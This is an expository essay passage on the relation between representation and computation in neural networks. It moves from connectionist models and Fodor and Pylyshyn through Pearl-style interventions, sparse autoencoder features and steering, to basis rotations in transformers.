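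One of their models holds facts about the members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Activating the unit for "Jet" switches on the properties of a typical Jet: single, in his twenties, educated to junior high school. Each property is true of 9 of the 15 Jets, but no single Jet has all three. The model produces this generalisation when the unit is activated; nobody entered it, and no part of the model stores it.

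A smaller model from the same chapter shows the arithmetic. Four units carry the sight of an object and four carry its smell:

| Object | Sight units 1 to 4 | Smell units 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | +1, −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Steak | −1, +1, −1, +1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |

To store one object, the modeller sets the weight between each sight unit and each smell unit to a quarter of the product of their activations. For the rose, the weights into the second smell unit are −¼, +¼, +¼ and −¼. For the steak they are −¼, +¼, −¼ and +¼. To store both objects in one network, the modeller simply adds the two sets of weights:

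| | From sight 1 | From sight 2 | From sight 3 | From sight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To smell 1 | 0 | 0 | +½ | −½ |
| To smell 2 | −½ | +½ | 0 | 0 |
| To smell 3 | +½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| To smell 4 | 0 | 0 | −½ | +½ |

Given the sight of the rose, the second smell unit receives −½ − ½ = −1, and given the sight of the steak, it receives ½ + ½ = +1. Both values are correct, and the other three units work equally well, even though every non-zero weight serves both objects. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of work by the philosopher Clark, calls such storage superposed. Interpretability researchers use "superposition" in a related sense, for features that share directions in activation space, whereas here associations share weights.

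McClelland and colleagues fuse stored knowledge with processing, but they do not fuse active representations with processing. For example, the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) on the sight units is an active representation of a rose and is separate from the weights. A modeller can replace it with the steak's pattern without changing any weights, or change the weights while keeping the rose's pattern fixed. In software terms, the connectionists moved facts from the data into the instructions, much as partial evaluation does, but the network still had data to act on.

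*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) makes the same division in the language of programs. The state of the system at any moment is a list of activations. One equation governs how the activations change, and its parameters are the weights, which Smolensky calls the system's "program or knowledge". In a network that learns, another equation governs how the weights change. Activations and weights have separate roles throughout, so the paper does not support the claim that representation and computation are two descriptions of one object.

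Smolensky also reached a version of Marr's joint choice of representation and process, but by a different argument. In conventional models, symbols have simple meanings, each standing for a familiar concept, while the rules that operate on them can be almost arbitrarily complex. The units of a network can do little more than add up weighted inputs and apply a nonlinear function. Smolensky argued that with such simple operations, a network with one unit per concept can't support complex tasks such as answering questions, so each concept has to be a pattern over many units. For example, a well-known model of how English verbs form their past tense represents the word "go" as a large pattern over sound features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

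Treating patterns of activity as representations makes it harder to describe how they interact. The model's definition specifies the simple interactions between units exactly, but the analyst has to work out the more complicated interactions between patterns, typically only approximately. Anyone who treats directions in activation space as a network's variables faces the same difficulty, because the network's exact operations apply to individual activations, and a compact account of how one pattern affects another may hold only roughly.

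### Whether one stored item can act alone

If stored items share all their weights, it is unclear whether one of them can influence a decision while another does not. Everyday explanations assume this is possible. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, imagine that a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would be enough to expose the lie, and we normally assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau used one, the other or both.

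Ramsey and colleagues built a network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, and trained it to judge 16 propositions such as "dogs have fur". After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly judged some propositions outside its training set, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales". They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more.

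A conventional database would store the added proposition as one extra entry, but the differences between the networks were many and widespread, and none corresponded to the new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer. They argued that if human memory works this way, beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them do not exist, though they did not claim that it does.

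The comparison between the networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks trained on identical propositions from different random starting weights would also differ almost everywhere. The rose and steak network also shows that associations can share connections without affecting each other's output. If the rose's sight pattern passes through only the steak's contribution to the weights, the second smell unit receives −¼ − ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 0, and the other smell units also receive zero. The steak association has no net effect on the response to a rose because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated. Related items, such as facts about dogs and cats, would interfere with each other, and that interference also lets a network generalise from one to the other.

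However, finding the steak's contribution requires knowing which pattern of sight-unit activity represents a steak. The summed weights fall into two blocks: sight units 1 and 2 affect only smell units 2 and 3, while sight units 3 and 4 affect only smell units 1 and 4. Someone who had only the weights would naturally split the network into these blocks, but neither block is the contribution of the rose or the steak. In this case, one has to identify the patterns before dividing the operation into meaningful parts.

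### The classical reply

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, as in a conventional computer. They argued that many connectionists had drawn the wrong contrast with this view by assuming that a classical model must store its rules as explicit statements and look them up. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, no machine can store all its rules that way, because applying each stored rule would require another stored rule, as Carroll's Tortoise illustrates. A machine that never has to examine or modify its program need not store any rules, since a designer can wire in the whole program.

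A classical machine does need explicit data structures, the symbols that it writes and transforms. A program that parses sentences has to write down the structure of each sentence, but its grammar can be built into the circuits. On this reply, merging stored knowledge with processing doesn't set networks apart from classical machines, since a calculator with its program in its wiring also merges them.

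Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the real difference between classical and connectionist models is in how their representations are structured. A classical representation of "P and Q" has a part for P and a part for Q, so a single operation that detaches the first part works on conjunctions of any length. In the networks they considered, the node for "P and Q" has no parts, even though its label does. The modeller has to connect that node to the node for P, and then separately connect the node for "P and Q and R" to the node for P. The architecture allows a network to have one of these connections without the other.

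Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that people don't have such gaps. Their example is a sentence that lists people who went to a shop. Anyone who can infer that the first person went when the list has two names can also do so when it has three. If so, a classical operation is independent of particular variables in a way that a connection is not. The operation applies to anything of the right form, including sentences new to the machine, whereas a connection joins two particular nodes. One objection is that a concept in Smolensky's networks is a pattern with many components, not a single node. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this would usually make little difference to their argument, since a collection of features is still not a sentence-like structure.

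One argument from the period tried to merge active representations with processing. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote Kosslyn and Hatfield, who asked their readers to imagine the letter A over and over and then switch to B. In a conventional computer, a stored item stays in memory until the processor acts on it, so fatigue would belong to the image-making routine and affect B as much as A. But experiments found that only the repeated object becomes harder to imagine. Kosslyn and Hatfield compared a mental image to invisible ink, which fades without a separate processor acting on it.

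Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that any representation in a physical medium will have effects of its own. They argued that experiments should decide whether the fading belongs in a theory of the mind or in a theory of the brain tissue that implements it. The analogy fits a transformer poorly, because an activation keeps its value during a forward pass instead of fading, so later steps can use it.

### Storing a number where other operations can find it

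Randy Gallistel and Adam King raised a related objection in their 2009 book, *Memory and the Computational Brain*. In an interview about the book on the Brain Science Podcast (2010), Gallistel discussed why computation needs a read/write memory, which neural network models don't assume. Such a memory stores a value where any later operation can fetch it.

In Nautilus, Gallistel describes asking roomfuls of colleagues whether the brain stores information by changing the connections between neurons. They all say yes. When Gallistel then asks how the brain might store a number that way, they are stumped or decline to answer. Gallistel suggests that learning may instead write something like strings of bits into molecular switches inside neurons. The model is DNA, since genes hold inherited information in a form much like a computer's addressable registers.

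Gallistel (2018), in *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind*, accepts that if memory consists of lasting changes in how well synapses conduct signals, then critics of the classical view are right that neuroscience has no evidence of physical symbols in the brain.

The rose and steak network illustrates Gallistel's concern. The weight from the second sight unit to the second smell unit is +½, and it affects the smell unit whenever the sight unit is active. But no other part of the network can fetch the ½ and add it to something else. The number is available only through the one operation its weight belongs to, unlike a number in a register, which is separate from the operations that might use it.

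*Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a critical review of the book, objects that Gallistel and King attack a straw man. It argues that most cognitive neuroscientists do believe in representations, and that it is far from clear that the mechanisms these neuroscientists propose are too weak to explain cognition. Gallistel and King's complaint is also partly out of date for artificial networks. A transformer writes values into its residual stream, where later layers read them, and its attention layers retrieve information from other positions in the text by matching content. Its activations therefore serve as a working memory. The complaint still applies to the weights, which do not change during a standard forward pass.

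### Two views in neuroscience

Neuroscientists now debate a similar issue, with some holding a Sherringtonian view and others a Hopfieldian one. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing circuits of nerve cells. Its supporters explain thinking by identifying particular neurons, what each does to the signals it receives, and where it sends the result. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who studied memory in networks of simple units. Its supporters describe a space in which each point is a state of a whole population of neurons. They treat thinking as movement through such a space, or a transformation from one space to another, and consider the wiring of individual neurons a secondary detail.

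Suppose a monkey watches a field of moving dots, some drifting together and the rest at random, and must report the main direction by moving its eyes. A Sherringtonian account starts with neurons in a visual area that respond to particular directions of motion. These send signals to neurons elsewhere whose firing increases as the evidence builds up, until it reaches a threshold and the eyes move. Recent findings have challenged parts of this account. A Hopfieldian account takes recordings from many neurons in the prefrontal cortex at once and plots them on two axes, one for the motion and one for the choice. The activity traces a path that runs further along the motion axis when the motion is stronger.

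According to *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, a 2023 CCN conference project, the Hopfieldian view grew out of recordings from many neurons at once and the failure of single-cell activity to explain many cognitive phenomena. The project's organisers and speakers included David Barack and John Krakauer.

The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views both need representations and operations to explain anything. A Sherringtonian neuron carries a signal about something, and a Hopfieldian transformation between spaces is an operation. The views differ in their choice of variables, and the operations change with that choice. If the variables are single neurons, the operations are what each neuron does to its inputs, whereas if they are directions in a population's activity, the operations are transformations of the whole space. Choosing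 between the views is therefore much like choosing a basis for the exclusive-or network's hidden layer.

### Marr's levels applied to trained networks

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recounts how philosophers and scientists have disputed the independence of Marr's levels since *Vision*. The dispute matters in practice for the study of trained networks. Researchers often study a system by analysing its representations, assuming that signals that explain more of the variance in activity matter more to what the system does. The paper describes experiments in which that assumption fails.

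In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to report two properties of a string of zeros and ones. One was easy because a weighted sum could compute it, and the other was hard because it was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly. In its last hidden layer, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5%, although the final step used a linear classifier to read both. A researcher who looked at the strongest patterns of activity would see the easy property clearly and might miss the hard one.

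The networks with the most similar representations also did not always compute the most similar functions. A network trained on both properties had representations very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy property and very different from those of networks trained only on the hard one. In some tests, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks.

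Part of the reason is that networks usually learn simple properties first, and these tend to dominate. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap. The other part is Marr's point that one computation allows many representations. A network can compute exclusive-or by drawing its intermediate boundaries in several places. These solutions discard different information, so no transformation fully converts one into another. Networks that all solve the task can therefore have quite dissimilar hidden layers. Interventions only partly help, because researchers usually intervene on features that the same biased methods have already identified.

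Lampinen and colleagues add an extreme case from cryptography. A machine that stores every number x as 2 to the power x can add by multiplying. It stores 3 as 8 and 4 as 16, and 8 × 16 is 128, which stands for 7. Homomorphic encryption applies the same idea to a code that nobody can read without a key. The machine calculates on encrypted values, and each step produces an encrypted value that decrypts to the result of the corresponding step in the original calculation.

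Someone who recorded every value in a machine that computes on encrypted data, but lacked the key, would find no readable variables, even though the machine carried out the whole calculation correctly. In Marr's terms, the designer has chosen a representation that hides nearly everything and algorithms that can still operate on it. Such computation is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may lead brains and trained networks to use simpler formats, in which the representation corresponds more closely to the computation.

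## Is every feature simply the output of a computation on earlier features?

The closest possible match between representation and computation is identity, where a network's features and its operations are the same objects described in two ways. *Zoom In* makes this view attractive by treating features as a network's fundamental units and weights as the links that join them into circuits.

### One node, two readings

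The car detector that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 draws on a detector for car bodies as well as on those for windows and wheels. In a network of this kind, each feature can be written as

f_i = ReLU(Σ_j w_ij f_j + b_i),

where the f_j are features in the previous layer, w_ij is the weight from feature j to feature i, and b_i is a bias. If we ignore where each part appears and pick convenient weights, the car detector becomes

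car = ReLU(windows + wheels + body − 2).

When all three parts are present, each with the value 1, the result is 1. When any part is missing, the result is 0.

We can read the node "car" as a value. On a photograph of a car it is 1, which represents that a car is there. We can also read it as a function, the rule "respond when windows, wheels and a body occur together". The windows feature is a function of the same kind, and so are the features it depends on. Substituting each function into the next makes "car" one long function of the pixels, which is how *Zoom In* can define a feature as a function of the input.

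Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, express the same idea in programming notation. In lines such as "is_wheel = ???" and "is_car = ???", the feature is a readable variable name on the left of the assignment, and the computation that produces it is the unknown on the right.

At full strength, the argument for identity runs as follows:

1. Every feature after the input is the output of a function of earlier features.
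2. Every operation has a feature as its output, because computing features is all the network does.
3. Features and operations therefore pair off one to one, and a complete list of either gives a complete list of the other.
4. What a feature represents depends on which inputs activate it, and the functions determine that.
5. So an account of what a network represents and an account of what it computes describe the same objects.

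Research practice gives this view some support. Olah and colleagues presented seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Four concern when the neurons fire, such as in response to photographs, synthetic curves, and gradually rotated images. The other three concern the circuit. The weights leading into the neurons implement a curve-detection algorithm, later detectors for circles and spirals use the neurons as expected, and a version with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original. The circuit would be no evidence of what a feature represents if that had nothing to do with what the network computes. But evidence for something need not be identical to it, so this supports a close connection between representation and computation rather than identity.

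The equation is also exact only when each feature is a single neuron. In the exclusive-or network, the direction h1 − h2 represents "at least one input is on" and takes the values 0, 1, 1, 1 on the four inputs. No single ReLU neuron can compute that from x1 and x2. To give 0 at (0,0), its bias must be zero or negative. To give 1 at (1,0) and at (0,1), each weight must then equal 1 minus the bias, so the output at (1,1) is 2 minus the bias, which is at least 2. The feature is still a function of the inputs, but computing it takes two neurons, one of which also represents the number of inputs that are on. When features are directions, they no longer correspond one to one with the network's basic operations.

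### Changing a value and changing a function

A structural causal model restores the pairing by giving each variable it computes exactly one equation, which determines the variable's value from its causes. Joshi and colleagues describe a forward pass similarly, treating the input as layer 0 and each later layer's activations as a fixed function of the previous layer's. If features and operations are ever identical, they should be so in descriptions of this kind.

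The standard way of intervening on a causal model treats a variable and the equation that computes it as different things. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop these models, introduced the notation do(h := v) for an intervention that keeps the variable h in the model but replaces its usual equation with the value v, leaving the rest of the computation intact.

At the input (1,1), the exclusive-or network has h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 2 − 2 = 0. Setting h2 to 0 gives y = 2 but leaves the weights unchanged, so the network computes h2 as usual on the next input. But changing the bias of h2 from −1 to 0 makes h2 a copy of h1, so y = h1 − 2h1 = −(x1 + x2) on every input.

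| x1 | x2 | y, original network | y, with h2 set to 0 at (1,1) only | y, with the bias of h2 changed to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A defender of identity can reply that setting h2 to 0 also changes the function, from ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) to the constant 0. This is formally correct, since Pearl's intervention replaces the old equation with a new one. We can also reproduce the effect of changing the bias by editing values, if we choose a new value of h2 for each input.

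However, the translation shows why a value isn't a function. Replacing a function with values requires its value for every input, because different functions can give the same value for one input. At (1,1), for example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), x1 × x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 all give h2 = 1. At most, the function could be identical to the record of the variable's values for all possible inputs.

Even then, we have to decide which function we mean. The output y has a local function, h1 − 2h2, which the network applies to the previous layer. It also has a composed function of x1 and x2, found by substituting the equations for h1 and h2. Changing the bias of h2 leaves y's local function alone but changes y from exclusive-or to minus the count. If a feature is the composed function, as in the glossary of *Zoom In*, then it is a computation by definition, but that computation is spread over every earlier step.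 If we instead compare the feature with the local operation that produces it, the two are distinct, because the bias change alters what y represents without altering that operation.

Researchers also edit values in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give a model the text "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and transfer part of the internal state from the same sentence about Tokyo into this run. If the transfer succeeds, the model answers "Japan" while its other information about Paris, such as the language and continent, stays the same. Later layers use the transferred value as they would a value computed from the Paris sentence, although it came from a different run.

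An edit like this bypasses the operation that normally produces the value, so it tests only the operations that come afterwards. Setting h2 to 0 shows how y depends on h2, but not how the network computes h2. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. An experiment can show that a component affects an outcome without showing what the component does. They cite experiments in which researchers removed attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) and later components partly compensated, by amounts that varied with the input. Those later components kept the same weights and gave different outputs because they received different values.

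### Inputs, and values that persist

The substitutions that turn the car detector into a function of pixels have to stop at the pixels. No operation in the network computes them. Likewise, x1 and x2 in the exclusive-or network have values that later steps use, so they are represented variables, but they are nobody's output as far as the network is concerned. The same goes for the words that a user types into a chatbot. (The words that the chatbot generates become inputs to its next forward pass, so an earlier pass computed them, but the current one did not.)

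A defender can restrict the claim to features after the input without weakening it much. Even so, inputs show that a variable can have a value and be used without any of the network's operations producing it. Conversely, the network computes the final output y, but no later step in the network uses it.

The residual stream causes more trouble, because a transformer can keep a value without recomputing it. If d is a direction of length one, h₀ is the initial vector and u_l is the vector that layer l adds, then the amount along d after L layers is

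d·h_L = d·h₀ + d·u₁ + d·u₂ + … + d·u_L.

Suppose layer 3 adds 1 along d, and neither the initial vector nor any other layer contributes anything in that direction. The value is still 1 after layer 20. To keep the pairing of features and operations, one would have to say that layers 4 to 20 each perform an identity operation on it. One variable would then have 18 operations, 17 of which do nothing. It is simpler to say that one layer wrote the variable and any later layer can read it. (Layers read the stream after a rescaling, so the same value may have a smaller effect as the rest of the stream grows.)

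Several layers can also contribute to one value. If layer 3 adds 0.5 along d and layer 9 adds 0.7, the stream holds 1.2, which no single layer produced. This seems to be common. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. They found enrichment neurons, which detect a direction and add more of much the same direction, and depletion neurons, which detect a direction and reduce it. Enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, and later layers tend more towards depletion. If the stream holds 1 along d, an enrichment neuron might raise it to 1.5 and a depletion neuron might later lower it to 0.8. It is natural to describe this as one variable that several operations adjust. Under the identity claim, each adjustment would instead produce a new variable.

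### What activates a feature and what it brings about

Gerstner and Schütze could make their comparison because an MLP neuron has a read direction and a write direction, and nothing in the architecture forces these to match. Their measure was the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. (One method of breaking a network into parts divides its weights into components that each have a single read direction and a single write direction.)

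Each feature in a sparse autoencoder also has two directions. The encoder direction reads from the residual stream to determine how active the feature is, and the decoder direction is what the feature writes into the reconstruction. Researchers usually identify a feature with its decoder direction alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat it as the pair because they consider reading and writing distinct operations. For autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the average cosine between the two directions is about 0.8 (an angle of roughly 37 degrees) in most layers and about 0.55 (roughly 57 degrees) in early ones. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines are well below Gemma's throughout.

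A feature can have different read and write directions without having two meanings. Suppose two features write along the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If an encoder measures the first feature by reading along (1, 0), it also picks up 0.6 of the second. Reading along (1, −0.75) removes this interference, because it gives 1 for (1, 0) and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between this read direction and the write direction (1, 0) is 0.8. The read and write directions differ only because the two features' write directions overlap, and both concern the same quantity.

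Comparing the two directions with the model's vocabulary gives better evidence. A language model uses one table, the embedding, to convert each input token into a vector, and another, the unembedding, to convert its final vector into a score for each possible next token. Liu and Deng compared each feature's read direction with the embedding to find the input tokens that activate it, and its write direction with the unembedding to find the output tokens it promotes. They then checked whether the best-matching tokens formed a coherent group, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https".

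In Llama, many features in the earliest layers had a coherent group on the input side, but hardly any did after the first third of the model. On the output side, the proportion rose from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. Gemma-2, which uses the same table for input and output, had similar proportions on the two sides. Liu and Deng tested the output side by setting single features to zero. Removing a feature with a coherent group changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, whereas removing a comparable feature without one changed it by about 0.13 at most.

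Some features mainly affected attention, by changing which earlier positions a position in the text attends to or how much attention it receives from later ones. Removing the features that Liu and Deng had identified as specialised for the first of these effects disturbed attention between 43 and 2,161 times as much, at the median, as removing a matched feature. Such a feature can have a precise function even if neither of its directions matches a recognisable set of tokens.

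In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the same contrast with two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its write direction promotes most. The output score measures how much those 20 tokens gain when the researchers boost the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They scored 100 features in every layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Features rarely scored high on both.

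One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Boosting it moderately has little visible effect, while boosting it very strongly makes the model write "school" over and over, as if the preceding word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it by the right amount produces a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Only the first feature could be described fairly well by what activates it.

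The difference matters for steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. On a standard benchmark, discarding features with low output scores made steering with sparse autoencoders two to three times as effective as previously reported. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several tasks and methods, that choosing features only by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour does not give the best steering.

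Even a feature's write direction doesn't determine its effects. Removing a feature subtracts its write direction, scaled by its activation, from the residual stream, so the immediate change always lies along one line. Hoang and colleagues measured how later layers of Gemma-2-2B processed that change by removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the scores of possible next tokens.

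One study examined "value-like" features, which help a model recall facts about cities, and "pointer-like" features, which are active whenever a model copies a word or follows a rule given in the prompt. Of 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 changed the scores in one consistent direction. About 19% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Of 239 pointer-like selections, three had a single consistent direction. Most of the others had scattered effects or fitted none of the patterns.

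Removing nine of the pointer-like features still cut accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. The pointer-like features' effects vary because copying "apple" and copying "car" are the same operation but have to raise the scores of different words. Hoang and colleagues tested only one layer of a small model, so the proportions may differ in other layers or models.

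A defender of identity can answer that all these later effects come from operations that have their own features, so a complete set of equations would include them. This reply preserves the claim for the network as a whole but not for single features. The equation for the "primary" feature specifies when it fires, but explaining why the model writes "school" requires the equations for later features. The encoder is also part of the measuring instrument. The network has no component that computes the "primary" feature as the autoencoder does, so even the claim that the network computes this feature is an interpretation of its activations.

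### Producers and consumers

Philosophers of mind have also asked whether a signal's causes or its uses determine what it represents. Ruth Millikan argued in *Biosemantics* (1989) that the uses do. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. Taking cover helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. Millikan calls the system that responds to a signal its consumer.

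The distinction between vehicle and content leaves out the consumer, and adding it clarifies what a node in a circuit diagram is. In the exclusive-or network, the function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is the producer of the vehicle h2, and the output step, which subtracts 2h2, is its consumer. A node labelled "h2" usually stands for both the vehicle and its producer, so we can read it as a value or as a function. The consumer belongs to a different node. Williams and colleagues describe vehicles as the things that enter into causal and computational relations with one another, and content as what makes sense of the resulting chain of causes. On that description, an operation is a relation between vehicles, not a vehicle itself.

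If Millikan is right, what a feature represents depends partly on how later steps use it, as Olah held for variables in a program. In that case, the feature's own equation is not enough to determine what it represents, and the premise that a feature's content depends on which inputs activate it is incomplete.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers an account of content that fits layered networks more easily because it does not require a separate consumer. In these networks, almost every step consumes some values and produces others. On Shea's account, content depends on relations between internal states and the world that the whole system exploits to carry out its task. The step that computes a value therefore does not determine its content alone, since a relation that the system never exploits contributes nothing to it.

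There is good evidence that trained systems hold information they don't use. According to Hu and colleagues, language models encode grammatical properties that their training task doesn't require. How accurately researchers can decode a property from the activations is also a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on it. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many visual areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Each unused quantity is a function of the input, so it counts as a feature under the glossary of *Zoom In*. But no later step uses it, so the network computes it without representing it as a variable.

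### Entities and activities

The argument for identity relies on the fact that features and operations depend on each other. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), an influential account of explanation in biology, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver accept this kind of dependence but still distinguish entities from activities. They describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, neurotransmitter molecules and receptors are entities, and binding is an activity. Binding requires molecules, and the molecules transmit the signal only by binding. An explanation that listed every molecule but left out binding would be incomplete.

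In the exclusive-or network, the activations are the entities, and weighting, adding and clipping are the activities. A list of the variables x1, x2, h1, h2 and y does not show that the last step subtracts twice h2. The usual circuit diagram does, because it includes the weights as well as the nodes. *Zoom In* likewise defines a circuit as features together with their weighted connections, so its framework includes operations as well as features.

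A network's architecture, weights and input together determine every activation, and therefore every feature that we define as a function of those activations. In this sense, every feature after the input is the output of a computation, though that computation may involve many neurons and several layers.

The three formulas of the exclusive-or network are enough to fill in its table of values, but the table isn't enough to recover the formulas. For example, x1 × x2 and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) both fit the column for h2, although at (2,2) the product is 4 and the ReLU formula gives 3.

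## Can the representation change while the function stays the same?

A network's end-to-end function doesn't settle what its hidden layer holds. The algebra is simplest for a two-layer linear network, which has no ReLU and no biases. Its hidden layer is h = W₁x and its output is W₂h, so the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁).

A network with first-layer weights AW₁ and second-layer weights W₂A⁻¹ therefore gives the original output for every input, but its hidden layer is Ah instead of h.

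### Moving an addition from one layer to another

Consider a network that adds two numbers. Its first layer copies them and its second layer has the weights [1 1]. Let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row.

| | First-layer weights | Hidden layer for input (3, 4) | Second-layer weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | (3, 4) | [1 1] | 7 |
| After | [[1, 1], [0, 1]] | (7, 4) | [1 0] | 7 |

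Before the change, the second layer computes the sum. Afterwards, the hidden layer already represents the sum, and the second layer only passes it on. The boundary between representing and computing has moved, but the network's behaviour is the same. This example applies Marr's point, that one computation can use many different representations, to an intermediate value.

However, both sets of weights had to change, because a second layer that still added would turn (7, 4) into 11. So the example separates the representation from the network's overall function, but not from the operations on either side of it.

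One could object that the hidden layer represented the sum all along. The second layer of the original network reads along the direction (1, 1), and the point (3, 4) gives 7 along that direction, so the sum already had a value, a carrier and a use. The 3 is also still present in (7, 4), as the first number minus the second. If variables can be directions, an invertible A only changes the axes.

The objection holds for this pair of networks, but it fails when a hidden layer drops information. A network also outputs 7 if its single hidden neuron adds the inputs and its second layer passes the sum on. Its hidden layer contains only the 7, so no choice of axes will reveal whether the inputs were 3 and 4 or 5 and 2.

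### What a ReLU layer permits

If there is a ReLU between the layers, A has to give the same result whether it acts before or after the ReLU. The matrix that moved the sum doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the first layer produces (3, −4). Applying ReLU first gives (3, 0), which A leaves unchanged. Applying A first gives (−1, −4), which ReLU then turns into (0, 0).

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that the matrices that pass through ReLU are exactly those that reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. It also proves that these are exactly the matrices that map the set of positive neuron axes onto itself, so one can recover the axes from these matrices. This gives an exact meaning to the statement that ReLU privileges the neuron basis.

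Rescaling looks harmless but changes how prominent a variable is. In the exclusive-or network, doubling the weights and bias that lead into h2 and halving its output weight gives

h2 = ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 2) and y = h1 − h2.

The outputs are unchanged, but h2's share of the hidden layer's total variance over the four inputs rises from 27% to 60%.

### Rotating the residual stream

In a transformer, no nonlinearity acts on the residual stream one coordinate at a time, so far more changes of basis are possible. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument. Write the update from a layer as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), and let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ = I. Replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with QW_out, and feed the new layer the rotated vector Qx. The result is

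QW_out σ(W_in QᵀQx) = QW_out σ(W_in x) = QF(x).

The altered weights undo the rotation before the nonlinearity and reapply it afterwards. Adding the layer's update to the rotated stream gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), which is the original updated stream rotated by Q. The same holds for attention layers. How much they draw on each position depends on inner products of vectors computed from the stream, and the altered weights leave those products unchanged.

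Whether rotating the stream preserves the function also depends on how the stream is rescaled before each layer. As *QuaRot* (2024) explains, a common method called RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from other directions. Engineers can fold that subtraction into neighbouring weights. *ARO* (2026) adds that the same rotation must be used throughout the network, from the table that converts tokens into vectors to the layer that produces the final scores.

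In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a language model with 200 million parameters and RMSNorm, and multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that read from or wrote to the residual stream. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, started at about 3.02, and the rotation changed it far less than retraining from a different random start would have. Engineers now use such rotations in practice. *QuaRot*, for example, rotates a model to spread out extreme activations, so that 4 bits are enough to store each number.

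Rotations preserve all lengths and angles, which limits what they show about variables. A sparse autoencoder would do equally well on the rotated stream if its old dictionary were also rotated by Q. Someone who treats single coordinates as the variables would have to identify the variables again, while someone who treats directions as the variables would find the same features in new directions.

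### How free linear networks are

Researchers often compare hidden layers using a representational similarity matrix, which lists the inner product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs and doesn't change under rotation. The matrix A that moved the sum does change these inner products. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the inner product rises from 0 to 1 because their hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1).

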